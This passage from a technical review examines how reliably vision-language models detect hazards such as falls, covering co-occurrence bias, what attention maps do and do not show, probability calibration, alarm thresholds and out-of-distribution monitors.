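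Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images of such pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was 10 points when they instead pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, covering at most a tenth of the photograph. Training on edited photographs reduced this gap to 1 point on new edits of the same kind but hardly changed the pattern on the generated images, so the model had probably adapted to the editing.

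The effect also appeared in LLaVA-1.5, a VLM built on CLIP, with a gap of 15 points on open-ended questions but only 4 on yes-or-no questions. LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the concepts in the question frequently occur together. A bias of this kind might produce an offset like Zhou's, since workers and excavators often occur together and a question naming both could push the model towards yes. However, Qu and Xie measured the rise on questions whose correct answer was yes, where better recognition would have the same effect. Questions whose correct answer is no would distinguish bias from better recognition.

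Zhou did not count anything in Qwen's or InternVL's training data either. The experiment shows that a worker's presence raises the score, but the claim that training statistics caused this is a plausible inference.

A scarcity of training examples also does not fully explain missed falls. Adding definitions to the prompt, without any new training examples, helped Qwen3-VL recognise many more fallen people in OmniFall, so the model could already use the visual evidence in many of those clips.

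### Odd poses and camera angles

A person on the floor may be upside down in the frame, foreshortened or folded over a chair. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of rotation by rendering 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated. People and models chose between two names for each object. People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% of the rotated objects right, so even in 2024 not all VLMs had this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues had selected some of the pictures because they fooled an image classifier, which made those pictures unfair to machines, but most of the VLMs also struggled with the others.

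Human bodies may be harder to recognise than rigid objects because their shape changes. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) asked models to judge whether bodies in pictures were anatomically plausible, and none did better than guessing. The models rejected plausible images, such as someone kicking a football or a runner viewed from below. An illustration in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) shows a human figure reduced to points of light. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised the upright figure, but tilting it by 20 degrees disrupted the answers of all three models shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This example is weak evidence of how often a model would miss a real person, because it uses a single figure without clothes, skin or surroundings.

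Changing the camera viewpoint also makes models perform worse. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked VLMs how far a robot had got with a task, and most did substantially worse when the pictures came from different viewpoints, with the largest drops in small and medium-sized models. For models that control robots directly, *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which success fell from over 90% to below 30% after changes to the camera. Those models had been fine-tuned on robot recordings and tend to overfit to the viewpoints in them, so a general-purpose VLM may not be affected as badly.

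None of these experiments compared footage of the same person lying in the same room in several postures, filmed from several heights. Without that comparison, pose and viewpoint remain plausible causes of missed falls, but how much they contribute is unknown.

### Small figures and poor images

Blur, darkness and compression could have a similar effect, but none of the experiments above varied them. The closest evidence is that Qwen failed to confirm the worker in 38% of Zhou's images, at least partly because many of the pasted figures were small.

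Zhou also provides an unplanned test of resolution, because its intervention experiments used smaller versions of the same pictures to save memory. Qwen's sensitivity was 86% on the smaller pictures and 85% at the default resolution, while its specificity was 22% instead of 26%. If anything, the loss of detail produced more false alarms rather than more misses. The differences are small and the scoring method changed slightly, so the results only weakly suggest that a model with a strong leaning towards HAZARD may keep answering HAZARD when the pictures show less detail.

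### Removing the danger from a scene

Zhou studied one kind of hazard, whereas *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) used a similar method on a much wider range of chatbot requests, from fraud to self-harm. Its benchmark has 1,181 combinations of an image and a user's message. Of these, 162 concern physical hazards, such as a question about combining two household products that are dangerous together. Li and Liu altered the text or the image to produce 2,452 variants, usually by removing whatever made the request unsafe. Only 903 of the variants alter the image.

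A model passed an unsafe-to-safe pair if it warned or refused at first and then helped once the danger was gone. The 11 models passed between 30% and 58% of these pairs. A model's pass rate is the rate at which it recognised the danger multiplied by the rate at which it then helped once the danger was gone.

| Model | Recognised the danger | Relaxed once it was gone | Passed both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
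| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 31.5% | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.5% | 85.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 58.4% |

Across the 11 models, those that recognised more dangers generally relaxed less often, as one would expect if the models differed partly in how readily they warn (a difference in offset, in Zhou's terms).

The high rates at which models judge edited scenes safer do not show that they understand how a danger arises. A model that relies on which objects appear together should also judge a scene safer when one of those objects is removed. Removing one of two dangerous products is this kind of edit, as is removing the worker from the excavator scene, which Qwen handled well. Keeping both objects in the scene but moving them apart is the harder test, and most of the edits in EviSafe don't do that.

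Li and Liu also asked the models to report the evidence for their decisions. The models averaged about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant text and for identifying the relevant visual details, but only 44 for explaining how the text and image combined to create the risk. This resembles Zhou's result, except that the relation here is between a picture and a request, and the scores rate the models' written explanations rather than their internal state. GPT-5.4 drafted the reference evidence and graded the replies, although its grades for evidence agreed with human ones in 84% of the cases checked.

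### Why stills cause false alarms and videos cause misses

Models often over-warned on still-image tests such as VERI but missed most of the events in several video tests. Splitting the score into an offset b and a gap Δ between safe and dangerous scenes could explain both results. With b = 0.7 and Δ = 0.6, safe scenes score 0.7 on average and dangerous ones 1.3, and both trigger an alarm. With b = −1.5 and the same Δ, the averages are −1.5 and −0.9, and neither triggers one. The model distinguishes the scenes equally well in both cases because only the offset differs.

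Zhou measured b and Δ only on stills, so applying this to video is an inference. But there are reasons to expect a lower offset in video. VERI's pictures and question both suggest danger, whereas in Yao and colleagues' test the model may have answered "normal" by habit when the prompt listed no anomalies. In OmniFall, the more ordinary "lying" was an alternative to "fallen".

Some earlier results help test this idea. Changing the offset alone should make hits and false alarms rise or fall together, whereas better recognition should add hits without adding false alarms. In OmniFall, giving Qwen3-VL the role of a fall-detection specialist moved hits and false alarms in the same direction, while giving it longer definitions added hits without adding false alarms. Yao and colleagues reported too little about false alarms to show whether their list of anomalies changed the offset or improved recognition.

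Ryu and Jung provide the most direct evidence from video. They improved LLaVA-OneVision's results by changing only its threshold, so the default threshold was badly placed. But an offset can't be the whole explanation, because at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, InternVL3.5-8B still missed about half of the falls in their surveillance footage. A model that separated falls well from other events would have missed few. Small, distant figures may also have reduced Δ.

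An experimenter could separate these causes by asking the same question about a clip and about a still taken from it. Lower scores on the still for both safe and dangerous scenes would point to the offset, while a smaller difference between the two kinds of scene (Δ) would point to weaker evidence. A single frame of a suitcase looks the same whether or not the owner is coming back, so Δ is zero and no threshold can separate the two cases.

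## Attention maps as a check on what a model looks at

Zhou had to edit hundreds of photographs to show that a model's answer depended more on the worker's presence than on the worker's position. An attention map seems to offer a quicker check by showing how much weight the model's internal attention gives to each part of an image as it produces an answer. The map is usually a coloured overlay, with red for the highest weights. If a monitor reports a fall and the red area covers someone on the floor, an operator will probably trust the alarm more, but the evidence gives little support for that trust.

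### From attention weights to a coloured overlay

A VLM computes each new token of its answer from the tokens before it, and its attention heads control how much each earlier token contributes. A head computes a query vector, q, for the current position. For every token it can draw on, it also computes a key vector, k, and a value vector, v. The weight on token j is

a(j) = exp(q · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q · k(i) / √d)

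where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

To make a map, a researcher picks the position where the model produces its answer and keeps only that position's attention weights on image tokens. The researcher then averages these weights over heads, and usually over layers, and arranges the results in the same grid as the image patches.

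Suppose an image has four patches, showing a lamp, a window, a fallen person and a rug, and the question is a single text token. In head A, the scaled score q · k / √d is 2 for the text, 1 for the person and 0 for everything else. In head B, it is 2 for the lamp, 1 for the text and 0 for everything else. The formula gives these weights.

| Token | Head A | Head B | Average | Share of image attention |
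| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question text | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.39 | not on the map |
| Lamp (top left) | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 52% |
| Window (top right) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12% |
| Person (bottom left) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Rug (bottom right) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 12% |

The lamp is the brightest patch on the finished map, and averaging hides the fact that head A gives the person more weight than any other patch. The map also leaves out the 39% of attention that went to the text. It does not account for the value vectors either, so a bright patch can contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

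Real models have far more heads (784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so the result depends heavily on which ones are averaged. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested layers on about 100 images on which people had marked the evidence for the answer, and kept the 10% of layers whose attention best located those regions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while roughly layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small areas. A map from the wrong layers could therefore suggest that the model had overlooked something later layers picked out.

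The token at which attention weights are read also matters. A model predicts the first token of the word HAZARD from the last token of the prompt. Weights read at the first token of HAZARD are used to predict the token after it.

The smooth outlines in published heatmaps usually come from blurring. In Gemma 3, each cell of the map covers a square 56 pixels wide, about the length of the distant figure on the platform in the opening section. Smoothing the map cannot show which part of that square mattered.

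### Gradients and reported saliency

A gradient-based relevance map starts from the answer instead of the attention weights. It shows how much the score for a chosen answer would change if each part of the image changed slightly. One common version, input × gradient, multiplies that rate of change by the value of the input itself:

relevance(i) = x(i) × ∂S/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, and S could be Zhou's hazard score. The map therefore relates to a particular answer, which attention weights don't. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a walking frame on its side and a person on the floor would each be enough to trigger an alarm, a slight change to either may barely affect the score, so both may look unimportant on the map.

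Both methods need access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide. With such a service, a researcher can only ask the model to name the important regions in text. This reported saliency is a second answer from the same model, which may list the regions that people would consider important even if other parts of the image determined its first answer.

### Comparisons with human gaze

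Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, tested GPT-4o's reported saliency against human gaze at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors, parks and other places for ten seconds each. GPT-4o received the same pictures and returned 20 to 25 weighted points for each one. Software drew these points as disks and blurred them into a heatmap.

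GPT-4o's maps had an average correlation of 0.515 with the students' maps and an average AUC-Judd of 0.806. AUC-Judd is roughly the probability that a place where people looked scores higher on the model's map than a place where they didn't. Gemini Pro reached 0.840 and Claude 0.779.

None of this measures the models' internal attention, despite the paper's title. GPT-4o listed points in text, and how it chose them is unknown. Wang and Vallejo asked it to predict where people would look during free viewing, although they call the results "risk heatmaps". They told it to prioritise hazards, faces, vehicles and readable text, and to favour the centre slightly. The students expected to be asked which pictures they liked best and least, so they were not looking for risks.

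The study shows that GPT-4o can predict fairly well where people look. It doesn't show whether the model finds hazards, because nobody marked the hazards in the pictures. The score of 0.806 is also hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as a blurred spot in the centre of every map. People tend to look towards the middle of a picture, so that baseline would probably also score well above 0.5.

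*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) came closer to a real test because its viewers had the same safety task as the models. Thirty drivers watched two-second clips from 100 driving videos, half of which ended in an accident, and predicted whether an accident was about to happen. On the last clip before the event, the drivers scored an F1 of 0.88. The best untrained models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, scored 0.62, and the best open model, InternVL3, scored 0.56.

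For the open models, Ryu and Wallraven computed input × gradient maps. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people and sky, by how much relevance each received relative to its size, and compared this ranking with one based on the drivers' gaze. The models agreed with the drivers less than the drivers agreed with one another.

Ryu and Wallraven tested whether the model's maps agreed more with the drivers on the videos it judged more accurately, as they should if a human-like map were a sign of a good answer. They found a significant difference in only one of six conditions, ordinary driving with a prompt that specified what to watch, and none in the accident conditions. However, the regions were so broad that a map centred on the wrong car still counted as attention to vehicles, so the test could have missed a real connection between looking at the right car and predicting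 the crash.

Emphasising the areas where drivers had looked raised performance by only about 4% for the open models and by less than 1% for the commercial ones. Most of the gap between models and drivers therefore seems to be caused by something other than where the models look.

### Locating the person and rating the danger

A robot that rates a scene as dangerous should at least be able to locate the person it might hit. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested three small open models on both tasks, using 1,243 images from a mobile robot. Each model chose one of four danger levels, based on how close people were, and gave the coordinates of a box around the relevant person. The study scored each box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total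 area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

The average IoU was 0.204 when the danger rating was right and 0.215 when it was wrong. Rudas and Kuzmenko conclude that a model may give a useful safety label without attending to the relevant part of the scene.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the boxes show what the models reported as salient, which isn't a direct measure of attention. The ratings were also close to chance, with weighted F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.24 against a random baseline of 0.25. If most correct ratings are lucky, they can't be related to the quality of the boxes. A more useful comparison is within Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the only one of the three models that located people reasonably well. In its best configuration for high-danger scenes, its average IoU was 0.488 when it recognised the danger and 0.464 when it didn't. Qwen drew a reasonable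 box around the person in many of the scenes it got wrong, so finding the person was not enough for it to judge the distance.

Robots that act on what their cameras show raise a similar problem. A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements instead of text. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on ordinary tasks with a risky object in the robot's path, moving the object up to ten times and stopping once the robot did something unsafe. On average, the six models behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of runs.

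An attention map might not give warning of such behaviour. In some scenarios, the models turned to the risky object instead of the objects they needed, and almost every task failed. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever the model did not attend to the risky object would probably not stop a robot that was reaching for it. Stopping the robot whenever the model did attend to the risky object might prevent this, but would also cause needless stops, since a robot has to attend to a knife to avoid it.

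### Training attention towards the hazard

A developer can also use maps during training, by rewarding the model for attending to the right place. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* describes one such method, Scene-graph-Aware Guided Attention (SAGA). The researchers developed it after finding that models detected hazards much better from a written list of objects, their states and their relations than from the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an F1 of 0.62 on images and 0.94 on lists that did not name any hazards.

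SAGA trains a small model to write such a list (a scene graph) before it gives its verdict. At the same time, it compares the attention map P with a mask M, which is 1 in the relevant cells and 0 elsewhere:

D = 2 Σ M P / (Σ M + Σ P)

loss = −log D

Because the values of P add up to 1, Σ M P is the share of image attention that falls inside the mask. For a given mask, training reduces the loss by raising that share. In the four-patch example, the person's share is 0.23, so D is 0.23 and the loss is 1.47. Raising the share to 0.60 would reduce the loss to 0.51.

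The table shows F1 on 256 generated test images, 93 of them hazardous.

| Model | No extra training | Scene-graph training only | SAGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

SAGA roughly doubled F1 overall, but for the two larger models most of the gain came from learning to write the scene graph. Adding the attention loss helped each of them find only about four to six more of the 93 hazards. The researchers trained each model once, so differences of that size could be chance. The smallest model gained much more from the attention loss, with recall rising from 32% to 58%.

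On 21 real photographs, each of the three models found one of the 13 hazards before training. After SAGA, they found four, seven and four, with no false alarms on the eight safe photographs. This is encouraging for models trained only on generated images, although the sample is tiny. The comparison also leaves out the version with scene-graph training alone, so the gain may have little to do with attention.

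The researchers show attention maps from before and after training for three hazardous scenes, and the later maps have more attention on the hazard. The loss rewards this shift, so it confirms that the training worked as intended but isn't independent evidence that the hazard region determined the answer. A bright region in a SAGA map also doesn't mean danger, because the training masks for safe scenes mark relevant areas too.

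### Right region, wrong answer

To study wrong answers from VLMs, Liu and colleagues measured how much attention each layer gave to the image region containing the answer, which people had marked for each question in the dataset. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, the deeper layers gave this region more attention than the rest of the image, even on questions that the models got wrong. In one example, a model refused to answer even though the answer was plainly visible and the model's attention was on it.

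These are averages over many questions. They show that failing to attend to the evidence can't explain all the errors, but they don't show what share it does explain. A model may have attended to the right place in most of its wrong answers and overlooked it completely in the others.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a likely reason for some of the errors. The researchers asked models to count things, such as a dog's legs, in pictures altered to contradict common knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often attended to the correct region but still gave a wrong count, which the researchers attribute to memorised knowledge about what such pictures usually contain. Zhou found a similar habit in the same model's answers about excavators.

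A map can mislead in the opposite way, by highlighting a place that contributes nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *See What You Are Told* (2025), found that some image tokens receive high weights whatever the question, even when irrelevant to it. They call this a visual attention sink. Removing these tokens did not affect the models' performance. The usual explanation for sinks is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. If the lamp in the four-patch example is a sink, the map would suggest that the model was looking at the lamp instead of the person, although the lamp made no difference to the answer.

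Cleaning up an attention map could remove real evidence. Liu and colleagues also found isolated bright patches far from the evidence. Their filter replaces any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average. This makes sense for evidence that covers several patches, but a person lying at the far end of a platform may occupy only one, and the filter could erase the spot an operator needs to see.

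Liu and colleagues found a more promising use for the maps. They highlighted the regions the model had attended to and gave it the edited image, which raised accuracy in all four families without any training. A hazard monitor could likewise use a map to choose which part of the frame to examine more closely. The map would only have to highlight the right place often enough to justify the extra query.

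### Predicting errors from a map

If maps could vouch for answers, they should differ between right answers and wrong ones. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common belief that a sharply focused map means a reliable answer. They used three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and measured sharpness in two ways. One was the number of separate bright areas. The other was entropy, where m(s) is the share of attention on patch s:

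H = −Σ m(s) ln m(s)

Entropy is zero when all the attention is on one patch and highest when every patch gets the same share. The map in the four-patch example has an entropy of 1.20, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four patches.

Neither entropy nor the number of bright areas was usefully related to correctness. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.501 and 0.505, where 0.5 is chance.

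A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA, with access to the correct labels, did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about errors, but not in a form that a person could read off a heatmap. (A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors reached 0.956.)

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which reports overlapping experiments, indicates how misleading individual maps can be. In 15% of wrong answers, the map was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Attention was scattered in 22% of right answers, often because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

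Sharpness is a limited test because a map focused tightly on the lamp gets the same entropy as one focused tightly on the person. These results therefore don't show whether attention to the correct object predicts a correct answer. Testing that requires someone to mark the object in every picture. During live monitoring, a separate detector would have to find the person first, and if it could reliably detect people on the floor, the system would have less need of the map. The three models are also small and fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

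### Whether the weights explain the answer

An attention map could fail to predict errors and still be faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the answer. Researchers were debating whether attention is faithful in text models before VLMs became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same output. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be considered the reason for it.

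Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input without asking whether a trained model could produce such weights. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Their reply weakens the claim that attention never explains anything, but it doesn't establish that a given map is faithful, which requires a test on the model and task in question.

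The usual tests change the image and check whether the answer changes. In a deletion test, a researcher covers the patches one by one, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. An insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the brightest patches first. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers.

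Suppose the model in the four-patch example gives HAZARD a probability of 0.80, and only covering the person makes much difference.

| Patches covered | In the map's order (lamp first) | With the person first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.48 when patches are deleted in the map's order and 0.36 when the patches showing the person are deleted first. A lower area is better in a deletion test, so this map ranks the patches badly.

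In a simple version of this test, Mann and colleagues covered the 30% of patches with the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The patches with the most attention therefore do include parts of the image that the models use. Comparing these drops with the drop from covering a random 30% would help show how well attention ranks the patches.

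Covering part of a picture can distort the result, because a grey rectangle on a kitchen floor is unlike most training images. The model may react to the rectangle instead of the missing person, or might even mistake it for a blanket over a body. Zhou avoided this by filling the gap with plausible ground when removing a worker. Zhou also tried to fix the errors by disabling the eight attention heads that reacted most to the worker's position, but the false alarms remained, which showed that a visible difference in attention may matter little.

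An operator can run a basic version of the deletion test without an attention map, even through a commercial service. If the model reports a fall, software can remove the person from the frame and query the model again. If it still reports a fall, something else is probably causing the alarm. If the alarm disappears, the answer depended on the person, but the model may still have mistaken someone doing yoga for someone who fell.

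### Reading a map of a fallen person

None of the studies above tested attention maps on fallen people, but their results still suggest how to read such a map. Suppose a woman has fallen in her kitchen and an engineer later reviews what the monitor did. The correct answer is "fallen", and the map may or may not highlight her.

| Brightest region | Model's answer | What the engineer may conclude |
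| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman | "fallen" (right) | The answer is consistent with recognising her state, but also with a habit of reporting anyone on the floor. |
| The woman | "lying" (wrong) | The model probably didn't overlook her. The class definitions and the alarm threshold are the first things to check. |
| A lamp | "fallen" (right) | The lamp may be a sink, or the model may have used a clue elsewhere or guessed. The alarm was still correct. |
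| A lamp | "lying" (wrong) | The model may have overlooked her. A closer crop of the floor would help to test this. |

The map doesn't establish the cause in any of these cases. When it highlights the woman and the answer is right, the engineer still needs clips of people lying down on purpose to find out whether the model can distinguish them from people who have fallen. When it highlights her and the answer is wrong, her patches may have lacked the detail that distinguishes a fall from a rest, so a better camera or encoder might still help. Because the vision encoder mixes information between patches, the patch that shows the lamp may also contain some information about the woman.

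During live monitoring, the operator has the map and the answer but doesn't know whether the answer is right. If the monitor reports a fall, the operator should check on the woman whether the map highlights her or the lamp, because dismissing the alarm could leave her on the floor for hours. Looking at the camera image is quicker and more informative than studying the map. If the monitor mislabels the fall as "lying", it raises no alarm, so nobody is likely to look at the map. This error matters most, and it was common in OmniFall's staged footage.

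An attention map is even less informative about an unattended suitcase. It can highlight the suitcase, but no image patch shows that the owner has left.

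## The theory of knowing when not to trust an answer

An operator who can't tell from an attention map whether an answer is right still has to decide whether to act on it. In decision theory, that choice depends on how probable the hazard is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Suppose that a false alarm costs C_false, a miss costs C_miss and a correct decision costs nothing. If a hazard has probability p, raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and staying silent costs p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

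p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a fallen person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending someone is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The system should therefore send someone even when the scene is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly argues that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

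Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A care home might count a carer's visit as a cost only when the alarm is false, but visiting someone who has fallen also takes time. Counting every visit raises the threshold only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000 here, but would raise it from 1/6 to 1/5 if a miss were five times as bad as a visit.

The formula treats each alarm separately, but staff respond differently after repeated false alarms. If carers stop responding after twenty false alarms in a day, those alarms do more harm than wasting visits, because they make carers more likely to ignore the next real fall.

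### Calibration at one chance in a thousand

The rule works only if p is calibrated. For example, about one in 1,000 of the scenes that the model gives a probability of 0.001 must be a real hazard. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with a single fixed threshold, the accuracy of probabilities away from that threshold hardly matters. A model that gives 0.3 when the true figure is 0.6 still triggers the alarm, because both are above the threshold. But if the operator changes the cost ratio, the threshold moves and the probabilities have to be accurate at the new value.

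Near a probability of 0.001, small errors can change the decision. Suppose a model assigns a hazard probability of 0.0002 to a group of scenes where the true rate is 0.002. The error is less than 0.2 percentage points and would barely affect an average over all scenes, but it means the model raises no alarm for a group that warrants one. Checking for such errors takes a lot of footage. Among 10,000 clips with a correct probability of 0.001, the expected number of hazards is ten, but chance could easily produce between 5 and 16.

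A probability that is calibrated on a test set also has to be corrected for how common hazards are in use. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of a hazard in use / odds of a hazard in the test)

The P(HAZARD) of 0.78 from the opening section is equivalent to odds of about 3.5 to 1. If that probability is calibrated on a test where half the scenes are hazards, the odds fall to about 1 to 244,000 on the twenty cameras, which record one fall in 864,000 clips. Because falls are so rare there, a clip would need a probability above 0.9988 on the balanced test to reach even the seemingly lax alarm threshold of 0.001.

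Zhou's score S is the logarithm of these odds, so a change in base rate adds the same constant to every score, as the offset b does. Elkan's formula assumes that the proportions of hazards and harmless scenes may differ from those in the test, but that their appearance does not. VERI's deliberately deceptive harmless scenes violate that assumption.

### Scores that stand in for the probability

In practice, researchers estimate how far to trust an answer from one of several scores. The simplest is the probability of the answer itself. For a one-word answer, this is the P(HAZARD) defined earlier. For a sentence of L tokens, a common version averages the logarithms:

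confidence = (1/L) × Σ ln p(token i | image, question, earlier tokens)

A low value means the model had other likely ways to continue. Some of those may be different wordings of the same answer, such as "on the floor" and "on the ground", so the score partly measures uncertainty about phrasing.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. The method works even with a commercial service that returns only text. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the confidence score. Both methods rely on a second answer from the same model, so if its encoder lost the detail that distinguishes a fallen person from a resting one, that detail is missing the second time too.

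Semantic entropy measures disagreement among repeated answers. Software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Usually a second language model does the grouping, by testing whether each answer implies the other. Suppose that six of ten answers report a fall, three report someone resting and one reports an empty room. The semantic entropy is then 0.90. If all ten report a fall, however differently they put it, the entropy is zero.

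Sampling adds little for a one-word answer, because the share of HAZARD among many unadjusted samples approaches the probability that the model gave it. Sampling is more useful for open-ended answers or when a service hides its probabilities. But *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) argues that disagreement among open-ended answers doesn't always mean error. Suppose a model is asked what is wrong in a kitchen where a woman lies beside broken glass. If half the answers mention her and half mention the glass, the entropy is 0.69 even though every answer is correct.

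An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is meant to measure how unfamiliar the picture is. One such score, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses a model like CLIP to compare the picture with several labels. Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, give the formula. If s(j) is the similarity between the picture and label j, then, leaving out their minus sign,

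MCM = max over j of exp(s(j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(k)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. A high score means one label fits much better than the rest, and a low score marks the picture as OOD.

### On the list and still misread

In effect, MCM tests whether a picture fits one of the labels on a list. The table gives invented similarities for three pictures and three labels, with τ = 0.01.

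| Picture | "standing" | "resting" | "fallen" | MCM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman resting on a rug | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Woman who has fallen | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Burst pipe, nobody in view | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

MCM correctly marks the burst pipe as outside the list. It gives the fallen woman the highest score of the three because the model matches her firmly to "resting". That answer is wrong, but MCM has nothing unfamiliar to detect, because "fallen" is on the list.

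The score can also miss a change in how pictures look. Ju and colleagues distinguish a semantic shift, where the picture shows something not on the list, from a covariate shift, where a listed thing looks different because of the camera or the population. With one model for eye scans, MCM detected everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC for scans of listed conditions from a wider-angle device was only 0.42, worse than guessing. A fall filmed from an unusual angle by a ceiling camera would also be a covariate shift.

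Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is general. Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty measure how hard it is to choose between known labels. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. Scores based on a network's internal features measure distance from the training examples, but a network may not learn features that its task doesn't need. After training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a network represented dogs much like cats, and a standard distance score detected the dogs little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

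Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not reliably detect errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. An OOD detector discards a correct answer when an input is OOD but inside the scope, and misses an error when an input resembles the training data but is outside the scope. OOD also has no natural boundary. In one of the paper's examples, brightening the test pictures in three steps lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and it is not clear at which step the pictures became OOD.

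Guérin and colleagues recommend judging runtime monitors by how well they catch the model's errors rather than by how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The two standards can favour different methods. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that scores based on internal features detected OOD scans better than confidence did, but were worse at detecting wrong answers.

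OOD monitoring can still be useful. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treat it as one of three complementary checks and apply the three to finding a runway during landing. The kitchen examples below are invented.

| Monitor | What it tests | Example in a kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | Do conditions match those the system was designed for? | The camera has tipped over. |
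| OOD | Is the picture unlike the training data? | Smoke hides half the room. |
| Out-of-model-scope | Is this model likely to be wrong here? | The model labels a fallen woman "resting". |

A monitor of the third kind can inspect the model's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the features the model normally relies on are absent, even if the picture looks ordinary and the output is confident. A hazard monitor could check for features that indicate a person on the floor in the same way, but those features would have to remain readable in new rooms. This can't be assumed, since Zhou's distance probe did no better than guessing on unedited photographs.

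### The same mistake every time

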